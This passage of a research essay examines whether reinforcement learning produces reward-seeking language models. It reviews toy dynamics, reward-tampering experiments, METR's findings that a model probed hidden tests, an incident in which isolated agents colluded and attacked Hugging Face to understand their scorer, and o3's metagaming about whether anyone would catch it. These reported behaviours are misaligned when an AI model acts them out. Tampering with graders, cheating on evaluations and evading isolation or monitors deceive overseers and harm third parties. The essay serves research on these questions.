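where $p$ is the probability of a reward-seeking attempt, $s$ is the average reward of such attempts and $l$ is the average reward of the others. The author calls $l$ the local skill because it consists of habits that may not help elsewhere. The difference $s-l$ is the skill gap.

Each of the three quantities is a probability-like number controlled by a logit, as in the earlier example with $z$. Gradient ascent on $R$ then gives

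$$\dot z_p=\alpha_p\,p(1-p)(s-l),$$

$$\dot z_s=\alpha_s\,p\,s(1-s),\qquad \dot z_l=\alpha_l\,(1-p)\,l(1-l),$$

where the dots mean rates of change during training. These three equations are a derivation from the expected reward and the post's verbal description of its dynamics, so the author's own notation may differ. The constants $\alpha$ are what the post calls learnabilities. They set how quickly each quantity responds to training.

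In the first equation, reward-seeking becomes more common when it earns more than local skill, but only very slowly while it is rare. If $s=l$, its frequency doesn't change. In the other two equations, each skill improves in proportion to the share of attempts that use it, so a model that rarely thinks about the grader gets little practice at doing so well.

Take $p=0.01$, $s=0.6$ and $l=0.4$, with all three learnabilities equal to 1. Reward-seeking attempts are rare but succeed half as often again as the others. The initial pushes on the logits are

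$$\dot z_p = 0.01\times0.99\times0.2\approx0.002,$$

$$\dot z_l = 0.99\times0.4\times0.6\approx0.238.$$

The push on local skill is about 120 times larger. In a single environment, local skill reaches 0.6 while $p$ has barely moved. The gap then turns negative, and reward-seeking slowly becomes even rarer. Reward-seeking can also win in a single environment if its skill is learned quickly enough to overtake local skill.

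With several environments, the result also depends on transfer, which is the degree to which an update in one environment changes the model's behaviour in another. Suppose there are $n$ identical environments, the tendency to think about the grader transfers fully between them, and local skill doesn't transfer at all. Every environment then pushes on the same $p$, so the push on $p$ is multiplied by $n$, while the push on each local skill comes only from its own environment. With 120 environments, the initial push on $p$ equals the initial push on each local skill.

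This compares only initial rates, so it doesn't give the threshold at which reward-seeking wins. The logit of $p$ has to rise from −4.6 to 0 before reward-seeking reaches even odds, while the logit of local skill has to rise only from −0.4 to 0.4 to catch up. If the skill of reward-seeking doesn't transfer, with 120 environments $p$ is still below 2% when local skill catches up. By the equations above, reward-seeking needs between 270 and 300 environments to win.

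The threshold can also be lower than 120 if what the model learns about satisfying graders transfers fully too. With 100 environments, the push on the logit of $s$ is then 100 × 0.01 × 0.24 = 0.24, slightly more than the push on local skill. Reward-seeking therefore keeps its lead while both skills improve, and $p$ keeps rising until reward-seeking dominates, even though the initial push on $p$ was the smaller one.

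In the post, critical diversity is the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. The main result is that critical diversity rises as the starting value of $p$ falls, in a nearly straight line on a log-log plot. The first equation shows roughly why. While $p$ is small, its push is proportional to $p$, so a tendency that starts ten times rarer needs about ten times as many environments to win. Turner's withdrawn premise matters here because without pretraining, $p$ would start at or near zero and no realistic number of environments would be enough.

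The author also simulated environments that differed from one another. Each environment was a point in an abstract space, and transfer between environments weakened with distance. Starting values and learnabilities varied at random. The simulations ran from 1 environment to 10,000. Reward-seeking again increased with diversity, as long as it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skill. The author tuned the distances to keep the critical diversity within a manageable range, so only the slopes of the resulting lines are informative, not the absolute numbers.

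### Where the toy model could mislead

This model includes no penalty for thinking about the grader. The author notes that reward-seeking is always fit only if we ignore penalties on things like the length of the reasoning, and if the language model is intelligent enough and the reward easy enough to infer. Suppose that each reward-seeking attempt incurs a penalty $c$. The gap becomes $s-c-l$. In the worked case, a penalty of 0.2 reduces the gap to zero, so the total across any number of environments is also zero.

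Smaller losses also matter if reward-seeking helps in only some environments. If it gains 0.2 in each of 30 environments with faulty graders and loses 0.05 in each of 70 where honest work already does as well as possible, training favors it overall only an eighth as strongly as it would if all 100 had faulty graders.

A commenter on the post suggested that its model should account for the effort of learning and reasoning, which could favour either local skills or reward-seeking. If reward-seeking still relies on local skill in each environment, a language model gains more by improving that skill than by doing the extra reasoning that reward-seeking requires. But local skills also take effort to learn, so if one general strategy can replace hundreds of them, training would favour reward-seeking however rare it was at the start. I think the second possibility is less likely for tasks like coding,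 where knowing exactly what the tests compare doesn't replace the skill of writing a program that passes them.

That example also shows why it is hard to sort attempts into two classes. A model may notice which values the tests use and then rely on the same programming skill it uses in any other attempt. In the toy model, practice at one kind of attempt never improves the other. The author calls this assumption probably quite unrealistic and suggests a version in which learning local habits also raises $s$. That version would make reward-seeking easier to reach.

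Treating the tendency to think about graders as one quantity is a more serious simplification, because working out what a unit test compares may have little to do with working out what a human rater likes. If 120 environments are split evenly among twelve kinds of grader, and the tendency transfers only within a kind, the reinforcement it gets from one environment is multiplied by 10 instead of 120.

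In the comments on the post, the author explained that the model is only meant to distinguish taking actions that lead to high reward from thinking about the grading process and optimizing for it. Another commenter then objected that this conflates two questions, whether an AI plans ahead and whether it treats the grading process as part of the environment to be optimized. Cohen's agent does both. But a high value of $p$ could also describe an AI that only checks what the tests require before writing its program, which is far less extreme than protecting its camera from asteroids.

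The assumption that local skill doesn't transfer is the most doubtful. Arithmetic, careful reading of instructions and debugging all help in many environments, and none of them involves the grader. Suppose that local skill transfers at only 10%, meaning that an update in one environment has a tenth of its effect in each of the others. With 120 environments, the push on each local skill is multiplied by 1 + 119 × 0.1, or 12.9. Both pushes now grow with $n$, and their ratio levels off with the push on local skill still about twelve times as large. By the equations above, reward-seeking never wins in the worked case under this assumption, no matter how many environments developers add. The prediction that diversity produces reward-seekers thus depends heavily on how much local skill transfers, which nobody has measured.

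Ease of learning could favor either reward-seeking or motives tied to a particular context. One commenter suggested that explicit reasoning about reward might help a model find effective strategies, even if it was bad at this reasoning at first. The same commenter thought it quite plausible that context-specific motives make the best strategies in that context more noticeable and easier to learn.

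The equations also describe smooth average updates, while real training uses samples. With $p$ at 0.01 and eight attempts per prompt, about 92% of groups contain no reward-seeking attempt. In Geodesic's simulations with small groups and large steps, runs from the same starting point ended quite differently, depending on what the first few groups contained. In a single run, a strategy could take over even if it loses on average, or die out even if it should win.

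Neither post fits its equations to the training of a commercial model. Geodesic cites experiments by Barzdukas and colleagues (2026), who built starting models with a known mixture of behaviours and found that reinforcement learning changed the mixture much as the theory predicts, but those models were artificial. More broadly, Brown and Young (2026) write in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* that the field lacks a principled understanding of how an agent's training history determines its behaviour in new environments, which is why they studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks.

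*Physics of RL* argues that testing its equations on existing large training runs would be hopelessly difficult, because nobody could check the assumptions one at a time. It proposes smaller experiments instead. Researchers would choose environments where reasoning about the grader helps, use supervised training to make that reasoning common enough to study, and run reinforcement learning on each environment separately. They would then measure how well the reasoning and the local skills carry over to environments the model hadn't trained on. They would also check whether training on several environments at once lets reward-seeking become dominant even when it starts out rarer.

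## Do language models tamper with their reward when they can?

Cohen's imagined agent takes control of the camera because the number the camera reads is its reward. Researchers can set up a modest version of this by letting a language model edit the code that scores its work. If training has made the model pursue reward itself, it should often tamper with that code, but if training has only strengthened habits, it should do so mainly where something similar has been rewarded before.

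### What a tampering experiment needs

An experiment on reward tampering has to let the model change how its reward is computed, for example by editing a test file, and tampering has to earn more reward than honest work would. A model that can already solve every problem gains nothing by editing the tests, so its leaving them alone tells us little about its motives.

Researchers also need a way to tell tampering from ordinary work, which is harder because programmers edit tests all the time. Suppose our model corrects the mistyped third test in the Roman-numeral task from MCMXCVI to MCMXCIV and writes a proper converter. It has changed the process that computes its reward and raised that reward from 0 to 1. This is tampering on a strict reading of the definition, though most users would be grateful for the correction. Deleting the third test instead would earn the same reward. An experimenter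 can distinguish the two edits by running some wrong programs against the edited test file and checking whether they still fail.

A model that can edit the tests and has no instructions about them might reasonably treat editing as allowed. An explicit prohibition removes this ambiguity. A comparison model that never earned reward from such edits shows how often they occur without that reward history.

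*EvilGenie* (2025) uses existing programming problems to test whether commercial coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google cheat. Hidden extra tests catch hard-coded answers, a separate check catches edits to the test files, and both language models and people review what the agents did. *EvilGenie* found that the language-model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases and that the hidden tests added little. Extra tests can also raise false alarms. EleutherAI found that many apparent exploits in its experiments were honest but faulty attempts that had passed a weak set of tests.

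EleutherAI also failed to produce high rates of exploitation in any reinforcement-learning run it could feasibly study. The models may have tried the exploits too rarely for training to strengthen them, so this result doesn't rule out that they pursue reward.

### Eight edits in 33,000 trials

In 2024 Anthropic tried to nudge its model Claude, step by step, towards modifying its own reward function. Turner reports that Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, even though the reward function was clearly broken. He counts this as support for his view because he had predicted that trained systems would not be motivated to tamper with their reward.

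The result is good evidence that Claude does not take reward whenever it can. If it did, and tampered in 70% of the trials in which it noticed the opportunity, it would have to have noticed it in only about one trial in 2,900. That is hard to believe if the flaw was obvious.

The absence of tampering is weaker evidence against a reward-seeker that considers the consequences. Such a model might expect an edit to its reward function to fail, or expect developers to notice the edit and retrain it. An instrumental reward-seeker that wants to avoid modification would then leave the reward function alone. A model could also have some interest in reward but a stronger habit of not editing reward-function files. Tampering is also only one way to pursue reward. Turner himself points out that reward optimization includes choosing ordinary actions because they maximize reward, and that nobody knows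 how to test reliably why a model chose an action.

A low rate in an evaluation also doesn't show that tampering would stay rare if training rewarded it, because a training run can include enough attempts for even a rare behaviour to occur and be reinforced. At Claude's rate, about 12 attempts would involve tampering in a run of 200 updates with 256 attempts each (51,200 in all). If one of these succeeded in a group of sixteen attempts where the others all failed, its advantage would be about +0.94, and training would make tampering more common.

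The artificial set-up also makes the result harder to interpret in the other direction. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews evidence of this kind and concludes that experiments have already shown that models can tamper with their reward, so the key uncertainty is whether they would do so under naturalistic conditions.

### What happens when tampering pays

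In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models the ability to tamper with their reward throughout training. They chose Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.2 3B because both predate the routine use of reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, so earlier training of that kind couldn't explain the results. The models wrote programs for medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a collection of programming exercises. The reward was 0.5 for a program that compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. The models could also overwrite the function that ran the tests, though no prompt encouraged them to.

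After training with access to the test function, Phi-4-mini overwrote it in 99.9% of attempts on the LeetCode test set and Llama in 78.9%. Two Qwen3 models, which had been through reinforcement learning before the experiment, reached 79.0% and 75.2% after the same training. When Wu and Tang trained Phi-4-mini and Llama without access and gave it to them only afterwards, the rates were 2.5% and 1.9%. Access alone therefore produced little tampering, and the high rates came from training that rewarded tampering.

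The behaviour developed in three phases. During roughly the first ten updates, many attempts replaced the test function with real checks, which the model's own program then failed. Wu and Tang call this failed hacking, but it may have been ordinary programming, since people often write a few tests after writing a program. The models then went back to trying to solve the problems, but had little success because the problems were hard. After about 25 updates, they began replacing the test function again, this time with statements that print a message and check nothing. The same pattern appeared in all five repetitions for each model.

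Strengthened habits can explain this sequence. Training could select among the many versions of a test function that the early attempts produced, and the versions that checked nothing always earned full reward. Two further experiments fit this explanation. When Wu and Tang limited the number of correct solutions that could contribute to an update, tampering took over sooner. When they used easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly and never returned to tampering, although Llama, which solved fewer, did return to it. Overwriting the tests would have earned Phi-4-mini full reward on the easier problems too, and more reliably than solving them, so a model that pursued reward and understood that it could overwrite the tests would have had a reason to do so.

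The tampering also seems to have depended on context. Without write access, the version of Phi-4-mini that had learned to tamper solved 1.2% of the LeetCode test problems, compared with 15.2% for the version trained without access. But it still solved 57.3% of HumanEval, a different and easier set of programming problems, compared with 68.2% for the other version. It had kept much of its skill but solved almost none of the problems similar to those where tampering had been rewarded. A model seeking reward should have gone back to solving the problems once tampering became impossible, provided it could tell that it was impossible.

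Wu and Tang also compared pairs of sentences to find patterns in the models' internal activity associated with shortcuts, deception and awareness of evaluation. They then measured these patterns during training, and the shortcut pattern followed tampering most closely. They suggest that the models represent tampering mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking and less as a deliberate strategy directed at an evaluator.

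This finding supports the habit account less than it appears to. One of the sentences used to define the shortcut pattern is about closing support tickets without fixing anything, because a metric rewards closures. Højmark and colleagues would call this reward-seeking, since it involves reasoning about what a grader rewards and acting on it. The sentences used to define the evaluation-awareness pattern are mostly about being watched or judged. So a model could show a strong shortcut pattern and a weak evaluation pattern and still be exploiting what it knows about its grader.

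### Redwood's reward hackers

The two models that Redwood Research trained to the point of editing their test files are much larger. They started from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. Højmark and colleagues report that the training scored only the finished solutions, not how the models produced them. Redwood's impression was that gpt-oss-120b responded more strongly to this training than Kimi K2.5 and reasoned about reward more openly. Both models also became more responsive to changes in their beliefs about the grader.

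Editing the test file is tampering under the definition used here if we take the developers' view that the file is part of the grader. But the model may treat it as just another file in a project where all the tests have to pass. Turner classes overwriting the reward function as reward optimization and hard-coding test answers as specification gaming. Editing a test file lies somewhere between the two, so his examples don't show how to classify it.

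Tampering does not by itself show a model's motive. One way to investigate would be to score every program with a clean copy of the tests and tell the model so. A model with a habit of editing test files might keep editing the copy in its working folder. A reward-seeker would have no reason to, and Højmark and colleagues expect that it would redirect its effort if it believed those tests no longer determined its reward.

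Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, describe similar training of the same two starting models, with Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt as mentor. These may even be the models that Højmark and colleagues tested. The exploits they found include both kinds of reward hacking:

- Some were tampering, such as overwriting test code, changing settings so that the tests didn't run, and replacing basic system programs with dummies that always reported success.
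- Others were specification gaming, such as copying expected outputs into the program, or calculating answers before a timer started.
- A few are hard to classify. For example, a program could return an object that claims to equal anything, so the tests run unchanged but their comparisons mean nothing.

On one set of tasks, gpt-oss-120b most often overwrote test code or data, or read the expected outputs and returned them, while Kimi most often hard-coded the outputs. Every kind of exploit earned the same reward, so the score did not favour tampering over specification gaming.

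Yudelson and Ivanov designed these tasks so that no single exploit would work on all of them, but both models found one that did. They replaced the system programs that every test relied on. This didn't become the dominant exploit, though the researchers think it might have with longer training. The result complicates the prediction that varied environments favour reward-seeking, because a single habit can earn reward in all of them if they share a weakness.

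The models' exploits carried over only partly to new situations. In one maze task, the models could search the file system for the reward function and exploit it. They succeeded the few times they found it, but they often didn't look very hard. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that training mostly taught the models a set of strategies, along with a slight drive to use them. They argue that a general drive for reward would have produced fairly even gains wherever there was reward to exploit. However, they acknowledge that the training may have been too weak or too focused on software, and that a small penalty on length may have discouraged exploration.

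Partway through training, Yudelson and Ivanov also added a prompt telling the model not to reward hack under any circumstances. They expected the exploits to continue, and wanted to see whether disobeying the prompt would lead to broader misbehaviour, which it didn't. The rate of exploits fell briefly, then rose again as training continued to reward them, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned the prompt. The later exploits are therefore unlikely to be due to a misunderstanding about what was allowed.

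### Finding out how the scorer works

Models outside these experiments have also tried to exploit how they are graded. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that a task prohibited. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model that METR had evaluated with the same standard set of tools. In one case, the model built intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

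The cheating was common enough to make METR's main measurement unreliable. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success.

Revealing hidden tests leaves the scoring process unchanged, so it isn't reward tampering. An evaluation score is strictly a reward only if training uses it to update the model. But information about hidden tests is useful mainly for satisfying the grader, so revealing them is harder to explain as a fixed habit than adding the same line to every difficult test. Højmark and colleagues cite it as behaviour that targets the evaluation instead of the task. They also report that versions of o3 searched for or read the grader in up to a third of samples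 on evaluations designed to detect reward-seeking.

The habit account remains possible, since a model could have learned a general habit of looking for tests. METR adds that prompts and the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, and its evaluation focused more on the model's capabilities than on its motives.

A security incident the following month provides stronger evidence that models act on beliefs about a scorer. OpenAI was running agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, on a test of hacking ability when some of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who investigated for METR, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many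 of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The attack grew out of a wider effort to trick or tamper with the scorer. The agents seemed to attack mainly to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI never implemented this check, so the agents, which had found a way to produce the expected answers, could have passed by submitting them. Instead, they put a great deal of effort into getting around the check they expected. Their behaviour followed their beliefs about the scorer, even where those beliefs were wrong. This fits Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking very well, and it is hard to explain as a habit that runs without regard to the scorer.

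It is less clear that each agent wanted a high score for itself. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which an agent that cared only about its own score would not do. Others risked less, because they believed the scorer would reject their answers anyway. The investigators didn't examine how the behaviour arose in training. They also had to use AI agents, which were often unreliable, for much of the analysis.

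### Turner's forecast

Turner has set out what would disprove his prediction that ordinary reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce a reward optimizer. A peer-reviewed paper, a technical report from a major laboratory or a credible replication would have to describe a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

1. The system faces clear choices between increasing its reward without completing the task and completing the task without increasing its reward. It chooses reward more than 70% of the time, across diverse kinds of task.
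2. This behaviour comes from standard training. Nobody instructed the system to maximize reward or trained it on examples of doing so.
3. The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing the reward function, altering stored values or deceiving the process that assigns reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task isn't enough.

A second, stricter forecast would also require evidence that the behaviour didn't come from stories about misbehaving AI, such as a replication in a model that had never read about AI.

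| Result | Reward over task in more than 70% of clear choices | Standard training | Attempt to influence the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Anthropic's 2024 experiment | No, it tampered in 8 of 33,000 trials | Doubtful, because Anthropic nudged it towards tampering | Yes, in those 8 trials |
| Phi-4-mini and Llama with write access | Not shown, despite high rates of tampering on one kind of task | Arguably yes, though with unusual access | Yes |
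| Redwood's gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 | Not shown | Arguably yes, though on tasks open to exploitation | Yes, if test files count as part of the signal |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in METR's evaluation | Not shown | Not established | Not in the reported examples, which revealed information |
| Agents in the Hugging Face incident | Not shown | Not established | Yes, though the signal was an evaluation score |

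None of these results meets the first condition. Phi-4-mini exceeded 70% by a wide margin, but a correct program would have earned it the same reward as tampering, so it never had to give up reward to do the task. On problems it couldn't solve, tampering didn't take the place of a correct program.

A proper test would use tasks that the model can complete, and make clear to the model that it can either finish the task for no reward or leave it undone for full reward. The tasks would also have to vary enough that a habit such as editing test files couldn't produce the same choices as pursuing reward.

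These studies therefore don't refute Turner's forecast, mostly because none of them gave models the choice it describes. The forecast also covers only part of the question, because a model that pursued the grader's approval without touching the scoring process would not meet the third condition.

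## Does reasoning about the grader show that a model is pursuing reward?

Researchers can't tell from an edited test file why a model edited it, so they also study the reasoning that models write before they act. A model that pursues reward has to work out what its grader rewards, and it may do some of this in writing. While working on the Roman-numeral converter, for example, a model might write that hidden tests probably check more years than 1994. This would show that the model had thought about how its program would be scored, but not that the thought affected the program.

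Researchers call such reasoning metagaming, a term from tabletop games for using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move inside it. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) defines it as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario's own story. A model can metagame even if it is wrong about the grading or hasn't decided whether it is in training, in a test or working for a user. Thinking about feedback that the prompt fully describes doesn't count, so a model that studies our three visible tests isn't metagaming unless it also wonders about hidden ones.

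### What changed while o3 trained

Schoen works at Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI. They studied part of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3, a stretch that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. They compared checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) with one another and with the released o3. Most of their detailed results come from five scenarios:

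- The model fills in a private survey that will decide what it may do in a later deployment. It then has to give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse upgrades if the answers seem too power-seeking.
- The model answers test questions after learning that a high score will block its deployment.
- The model has to log readings that exceed a required limit, while its prompt pushes it strongly towards a goal that honest records would endanger.
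- The model receives an impossible software task and can either admit this or claim to have finished.
- The model plays a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which deceiving the other player may raise its score.

An automated monitor flagged samples whose reasoning contained metagaming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also built measures for particular scenarios. This took a lot of manual reading because the model used unexpected words for graders and overseers. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early in training but later became more common and more often referred to something outside the scenario.

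Metagaming increased during training, both in alignment scenarios and on OpenAI's internal tests of hard engineering work. A narrower measure, the share of samples in which the model wrote that it was in a test of its alignment, rose from 2% to 20.6% in the alignment scenarios, even though the training contained no such scenarios. It stayed at zero on the engineering tests. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase in metagaming, because in the log scenario metagaming rose steadily while the reasoning stayed about the same length.

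Schoen and Nitishinskaya ran the question-answering scenario in two versions, which helps show what triggers this reasoning. Both versions told the model that it was being evaluated, but in one a score above a threshold would block deployment, and in the other a score below it would. Reasoning about the evaluation increased over training only where a high score would block deployment. If the model had simply learned to discuss tests whenever a prompt mentions one, this reasoning should have increased in both versions. A habit triggered by a narrower cue, such as a penalty for doing well, could still explain the difference.

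It is unclear why training strengthened metagaming. The observed rate of successful reward hacking stayed very low across the training environments during this period, so cheating seldom brought the model reward. Metagaming may instead have helped the model do better work. For example, a model that expects a hidden test with an empty input will write a program that handles empty inputs. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suspect that metagaming is so widely useful that reinforcement learning tends to select for it in capable models. Training can also strengthen reasoning that accompanies successful attempts only by chance, but more recent training runs showed the same increase, which makes chance a weaker explanation.

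The reasoning led to good behaviour as well as bad. In one sample, the model was told not to use code for its calculations. It considered using code anyway, reasoned that someone inspecting the conversation would see it, and decided to obey. In the survey scenario, it reasoned that it could lie because the board couldn't check its answers, then considered that a hidden evaluation might compare the two copies. Over training, reasoning about oversight in the survey scenario increased greatly, but the rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started.

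Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no sample in which the model took on a villainous character, as some models do after narrow training on bad behaviour. They also gave it questions that other researchers have used to detect broad misalignment, and found no misaligned answers or reasoning. So general malice caused by training probably doesn't explain why the model reasoned about graders. This finding doesn't help much in deciding whether the model follows habits or pursues reward, since neither requires malice.

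### What safety training removed

OpenAI gave o3 safety training before releasing it, and the effect on metagaming differed greatly between scenarios. On the impossible software task, metagaming fell from 62.1% of samples to 58.3%. In the question-answering scenario, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In the log scenario, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%.

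The log scenario looks like a success, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to keep honest logs for good reasons or learned to leave its thoughts about the grader out of its written reasoning. Safety training has its own graders, and a model could satisfy them by slightly revising its expectations about what earns reward. It would then behave well wherever it expected that kind of grader, without caring any more about honest logs than before.

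The same difficulty applies to the sample in which the model decided not to use code. A model that obeys because someone may be watching could disobey when it believes nobody is. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model working for a customer with sensitive data, which might conclude its actions are less likely to be logged.

Metagaming seems to be rare in everyday use, at least in what models write. The researchers confirmed it by hand in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. The two rates come from different models and aren't comparable. The model didn't show awareness that it was in deployment in any of the confirmed cases.

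### Is it only careful reading?

A critic of the study has argued that any capable reader would do much of this reasoning. A language model receives only text, and it understands the text partly by working out where it came from and what its author wanted. Players of a tabletop game share a rulebook that settles what belongs to the game, but a model has none. Suppose two people send the same prompt for a coding task. One wants a program and has not thought about grading, while the other assumes the model will consider how the program will be assessed. Considering the assessment would be metagaming in the first case and part of the job in the second. To find out which case it is in, the model has to think about the author, who is outside the scenario in both.

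The critic's main example is a question from a published test of what models know about themselves. The question shows the model a passage and asks whether it is part of a process developers use to oversee the model's behaviour. The late o3 checkpoint tried to remember which dataset the question came from and what its writers might have meant. The question is about testing and oversight, so it is hard to see how the model could have answered it without thinking about them.

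One of the study's authors replied that the concept does need a better definition but still describes something real in the clearer cases, where the model reasons about monitoring or reward that the task never mentions. He added that the study had described metagaming as generally useful and not harmful in itself. He agreed that the study should have explained that it included the confusing example to show how hard such reasoning can be to interpret.

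The objection is convincing for the question about oversight but much less so for the instruction not to use code. In that sample, the model restated the instruction correctly and then considered whether anyone would find out if it disobeyed. Knowing whether it would be caught wouldn't have helped it understand what the author wanted. Other cases are less clear. A model that wonders what the hidden tests check may be trying to learn what the user needs or the least it can get away with.

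The critic doesn't deny that models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, but doubts that this explains their quirks in everyday use, which look more like reflexes.

### An even number or an odd one

One way to answer the objection is to make the author's wishes plain. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a test in which the prompt asks for an even number, but a stray metadata field indicates that an odd number will earn the reward, so an odd answer counts as gaming. The researchers left out any story to avoid the question of whether the scenario was real. They could then change the prompt one sentence at a time, for instance by telling the model that this was a test of reward hacking.

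The late checkpoint gamed the test more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. The wording of the instructions had a large effect on the rates, but the late checkpoint stayed ahead of the other two across the different wordings. The researchers also tried several changes that might have stopped it:

- They renamed the reward field, and the gaming stayed coherent across the different names.
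- They wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a programming language known for being almost unreadable. The late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and followed it.
- They stated, more and more emphatically, that following the hint would be misaligned and that they didn't want it. The late checkpoint still followed it some of the time.
- They warned of audits and varied the stated chance of one. The model responded somewhat, but was still willing to follow the hint when it was almost certain to be caught.
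- They stated outright that people would review the reasoning whenever the model followed the hint. This didn't reduce the rate to zero either.

Confusion about what the author wanted can't easily explain these results, since the author eventually stated it in the prompt in several ways. The Brainfuck variant is also evidence against a simple habit of copying any visible hint, because the model had to do a lot of work to find out what the hint was before using it. But training on hard problems may produce a general habit of decoding whatever looks like a puzzle and using the result. A useful comparison would be to encode a remark unrelated to reward, such as a note that the previous user received an odd number, and check whether the model follows that too.

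The warnings are harder to interpret, because the model's persistence in following the hint fits both accounts. A habit would continue regardless of the warnings. A reward-seeker should stop if it believes that reviewers will mark it down, but the model often argued that the warnings were a bluff, in one case because the dataset was too large for people to review. A reward-seeker with that belief would keep following the hint. The belief could also be an excuse for something the model was going to do anyway, and the written reasoning looks the same in both cases.

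For this reason the toy-environment post advises against taking any single prompt at face value, since a model told that odd answers will lead to shutdown may not believe it. The model typically considers every plausible interpretation, often several times, and the test measures which one it leans towards and how this changes with training.

The released o3 may have gamed less because safety training weakened its interest in the reward field, or because it had become better at recognising such tests. One of the researchers thinks recognition probably plays a large part, since the released model writes about it at length when it declines the hint. Nobody has yet checked this by testing whether altering the written reasoning changes the answer. Schoen and Nitishinskaya add that reasoning about reward increased again when a safety-trained model received more capabilities training, though they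 haven't studied this in depth.

Højmark and colleagues used a version with the numbers reversed, in which the user asks for an odd number and the metadata rewards an even one. They also ran four other tests, which either set the grader's preferences against someone else's or asked the model directly whom it tries to please. The early checkpoint appeared more reward-seeking on two of the five tests, the late checkpoint on two others, and they tied on one. So the higher rate of gaming late in training doesn't extend to every test where a model can learn what its grader rewards.

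### Four meanings of one sentence

Suppose that our model has read the mistyped test, which expects MCMXCVI for 1994 instead of the correct MCMXCIV, and writes, "To get higher reward, I should return the value in the test." This seems to settle the matter, but Turner's 2025 follow-up argues that it doesn't, because a sentence of this form could have any of four explanations:

1. The wording is loose, and "reward" is shorthand for doing well.
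2. The model is imitating text about AI systems, which often describes them as reasoning about reward.
3. The model wants reward as a means to something else.
4. The model values reward for itself.

People also use phrases like "want to get reward" loosely. A commenter under Turner's essay admits to saying all the time that reinforcement learning makes an AI "want to get reward", meaning that the AI does things that would make an untampered reward function give a higher value. A model that pursued only this would have no reason to overwrite the reward value.

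In one sample, o3 used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, which suggests that it wasn't referring to the number used to update its parameters. But loose wording can't fully explain the evidence from o3, because during training the model also searched more often for a grader that it assumed to exist, and wording alone wouldn't cause that.

Imitation of AIs described in pretraining text could explain why a model reasons about reward at the start of reinforcement learning. It explains less well why such reasoning later became more common, since the early and late checkpoints had learned from the same pretraining text. Reinforcement learning may have strengthened the imitation because it helped the model earn reward. If so, the model would have started by copying a stereotype of an AI that thinks about its grader and then come to use those thoughts to choose its actions,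 which is close to becoming a reward-seeker.

Researchers can test whether a sentence about the grader affects what the model does by deleting it and letting the model continue from that point. If the model hard-codes the Roman numerals just as often without the sentence, the sentence probably didn't cause the hard-coding. But the test can miss a real effect, because the model may reason about the grader again a few lines later, or do so without writing it down.

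Even if the sentence affects the program, deleting it won't show whether the model wants reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, because the immediate effect is the same in both cases. Højmark and colleagues use a definition that covers both cases but excludes imitation that leaves the model's actions unchanged.

They also treat metagaming and reward-seeking as separate properties. A model could metagame without seeking reward by reasoning about hidden tests and then writing an honest converter that it expects will fail them. A model could also seek reward without metagaming if the prompt told it everything it believed about the grader.

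### Evidence beyond the written reasoning

A model's actions give a partial check on what it writes. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints wrote about satisfying a grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took final actions that targeted the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model appeared to target the grader without having written about it. The true share could be higher, because the model may have written about the grader in some transcripts and then taken a final action that didn't target it.

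These percentages depend on labels that Højmark and colleagues describe as noisy. Another language model, GPT-5.4 mini, assigned the labels by judging whether pleasing the grader was the main explanation for an action, which is the question in dispute. The tests also put information about graders where the model was likely to find it, so the percentages are weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

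Metagaming increased from the early checkpoint to the late one, but these two measures stayed roughly flat on the same tests. The late checkpoint searched for grading files more often, although this count includes files the model came across while exploring and then read. If metagaming reliably indicated reward-seeking, all of these measures should have risen together.

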